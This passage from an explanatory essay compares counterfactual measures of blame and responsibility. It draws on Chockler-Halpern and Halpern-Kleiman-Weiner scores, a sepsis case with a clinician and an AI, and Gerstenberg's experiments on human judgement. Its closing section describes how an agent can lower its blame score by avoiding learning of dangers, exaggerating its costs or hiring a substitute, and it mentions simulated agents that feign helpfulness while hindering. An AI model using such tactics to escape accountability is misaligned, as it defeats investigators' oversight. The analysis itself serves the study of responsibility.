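3. Draw chance events afresh, since the agent couldn't know how they would turn out.
4. Simulate the recorded action as well as the alternative, and compare the probabilities of harm.

The last step is easy to overlook. In a comparison with the recording, the recorded harm is certain because it happened, but the agent faced only a risk of that harm when it acted.

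This makes a large difference in the icy junction example, where braking late stops a car with probability 0.8 and braking earlier stops it with probability 0.9. Suppose the driver knew these figures and braking earlier would have had no drawbacks.

| Ice | Chance that earlier braking would have prevented this crash | Expected responsibility | Expected change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally slippery everywhere | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
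| independent patches | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| one patch, in one place or another | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The third column is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame if the driver also knew how the ice formed. It equals the second column multiplied by 0.2, the crash probability at the time of the decision. The fourth column is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score. It is the difference between the two crash rates, so it is the same in every row and doesn't depend on the untestable assumptions about hidden luck.

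However, the score no longer depends on whether there is a crash, so a driver who brakes late and stops safely is just as blameworthy as one who brakes late and hits somebody. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and treat causation, which depends on what happened, as a separate component of moral responsibility.

In the sepsis case, causal responsibility is hard to separate from blame. When the clinician chose ventilation over vasopressors in round 10, 26.5% of the choice's effect ran through the AI's later responses. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* suggests that a clinician might be expected to foresee the effect on the patient but not the AI's responses, especially after working only with earlier versions of the AI. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

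This correction is sensible, but it accounts for only one thing the clinician didn't know. The effect, a 0.82 chance of success, is still calculated from the complete record, using chance events inferred from a treatment that failed. Suppose in round 10 the clinician had good reason to expect ventilation to succeed 60% of the time and vasopressors 65%. The expected difference would be 0.05, so 73.5% of the much larger measured effect would badly overstate the blame. The percentage also depends on the order in which the decomposition credits joint effects and on the assumption about noise. The percentage is best read as an upper limit on how much of the measured effect the clinician should answer for, provided that the AI's responses were the only part nobody could have foreseen.

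### How people judge responsibility

Gerstenberg (2024) argues in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that people make similar comparisons. He describes a counterfactual simulation model in which people have a mental model of the world, can change something in it, and can simulate what follows. In the original experiments, participants judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a goal. The more certain they were that the result would have been different without the first ball, the more strongly they judged it to be a cause.

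People also have intentions, so later versions of the model include them. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed participants a red figure trying to reach a star in time while a blue one moved boxes into or out of its way. Separate groups rated what blue intended, how likely red would have been to succeed without blue, how much effort blue put in, and how responsible blue was.

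The model infers the blue agent's intention from its moves. It then removes blue and simulates the red agent many times. At each step, red follows its recorded path with a fixed probability, and once it leaves that path, it chooses its own moves. The model predicts responsibility from a weighted sum of the inferred intention and the simulation results.

In the first experiment, the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' counterfactual ratings and at 0.93 with their ratings of intention. Combining counterfactuals and intentions predicted judgements of responsibility best in all three experiments. Participants held blue more responsible for a success that red couldn't have achieved alone than for one that red could have, even though blue seemed equally helpful in both. When red succeeded despite blue's attempt to hinder it, they gave blue little responsibility. Simulating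 alternatives is therefore an important part of judging responsibility, but people also assess motive.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a human and an AI sharing the driving on a commute. Fifty participants watched eight pairs of trips, all of which arrived late, and rated both drivers from 0 to 100. The two trips in each pair had the same route and the same decisions, but traffic elsewhere differed. As a result, the opposite choice by the human about who should drive would have got the car there on time in only one of the two.

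This difference affected how responsible participants held the human, although the human didn't know at the start where the congestion was. A theory of blame based on the human's beliefs would give both trips in a pair the same score. People evidently let facts that emerge later influence their judgement, which is a reason for investigators to specify explicitly what the agent knows. Judgements about the AI were simpler and depended on how much it had actually contributed to the failure. A single counterfactual score for both drivers would therefore match people's judgements of only one of them.

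Experiments with larger groups have tested how people treat agents who could have changed the result only in combination. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found in three experiments that blame depends on the number of ways in which an agent could have become decisive. This supports scores that count every cause over Chockler and Halpern's, which uses only the shortest route to becoming decisive. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, add that it matters how important an agent seemed before anybody acted. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, find that it also matters how easily somebody else could have taken the person's place.

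People's judgements also depend on factors other than alternative outcomes. *Lucky or clever?* tests a model in which people blame somebody for a bad result partly according to how much the action lowers their opinion of that person. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) notes that judgements of causation are well known to depend on what is normal or typical. The purpose of the judgement matters too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but gave more weight to the harm it caused when deciding on punishment.

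### Duty, law and intention

A common objection to all these scores is that blame depends on what people owe one another. Suppose a lifeguard and a holidaymaker both watch a swimmer drown, and either could have saved the swimmer with the same certainty and effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives them the same blameworthiness, even though only the lifeguard had a duty to be watching and to go in.

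This measure of blameworthiness also leaves out intention. Somebody who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one counts as fully blameworthy for the one death, because leaving the lever alone would have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The person at the lever would have pulled it even if nobody had been on the other track, and so did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't combine blameworthiness and intention into one number because it isn't clear how, and they concede that others might call their blameworthiness "responsibility".

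The law departs from the responsibility scores even when it is only deciding who pays for damage. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Chockler and Halpern give each thrower a degree of responsibility of ½. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that penalties reflect considerations besides blame, and that relative blame still matters when Suzy tries to recover some of the money from Billy. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley shares fit some case law in which the damage done by one wrongdoer depends on what earlier ones did.

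Calculating a score requires some moral judgement, even if the score is only one input to a decision about blame. The usual defence, which is fair up to a point, is that duty, law and intention are left to whoever makes that decision. Chockler and Halpern say openly that their definitions don't settle moral questions. But the investigator has to decide what the doctor should have read, which is a question about a doctor's duties. Deciding how heavily a personal cost should count raises the same kind of question. A published score is therefore much more useful if it comes with the beliefs and costs used to calculate it, so that a court can substitute its own.

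### Acting to lower a score

An agent that knows how an investigator will calculate its score can try to lower it. Behaving more safely should be the best way to do this, but it doesn't always lower a score based on the Shapley value. Mu and Najib's example of the vehicle with poor brakes and the two-agent proof by Triantafyllou and colleagues both showed this.

Theories of blame give agents further ways to lower their scores. An agent can avoid learning about a danger, which works unless the investigator uses the beliefs the agent should have had. It can also exaggerate its costs. If member 2 of the committee had convinced the investigator that switching would cost her 2,000 instead of 500, her blame would have fallen from 0.120 to 0.073.

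An agent can also arrange for a substitute to bring about the same outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an election in which the army will install its favourite candidate if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, a person who votes for him has a blameworthiness of 0 for his taking office, which they find reasonable. By the same reasoning, a poisoner who had hired a second assassin certain to succeed if the poison failed would have a blameworthiness of 0 for the victim's death. The investigator can avoid this result by starting the model earlier, so that hiring the second assassin is one of the actions under investigation.

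In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, some of the simulated blue figures plan their moves to appear helpful while trying to hinder. Their moves are then poor evidence of their intentions, but removing a blue figure from the scene would still show what difference it made.
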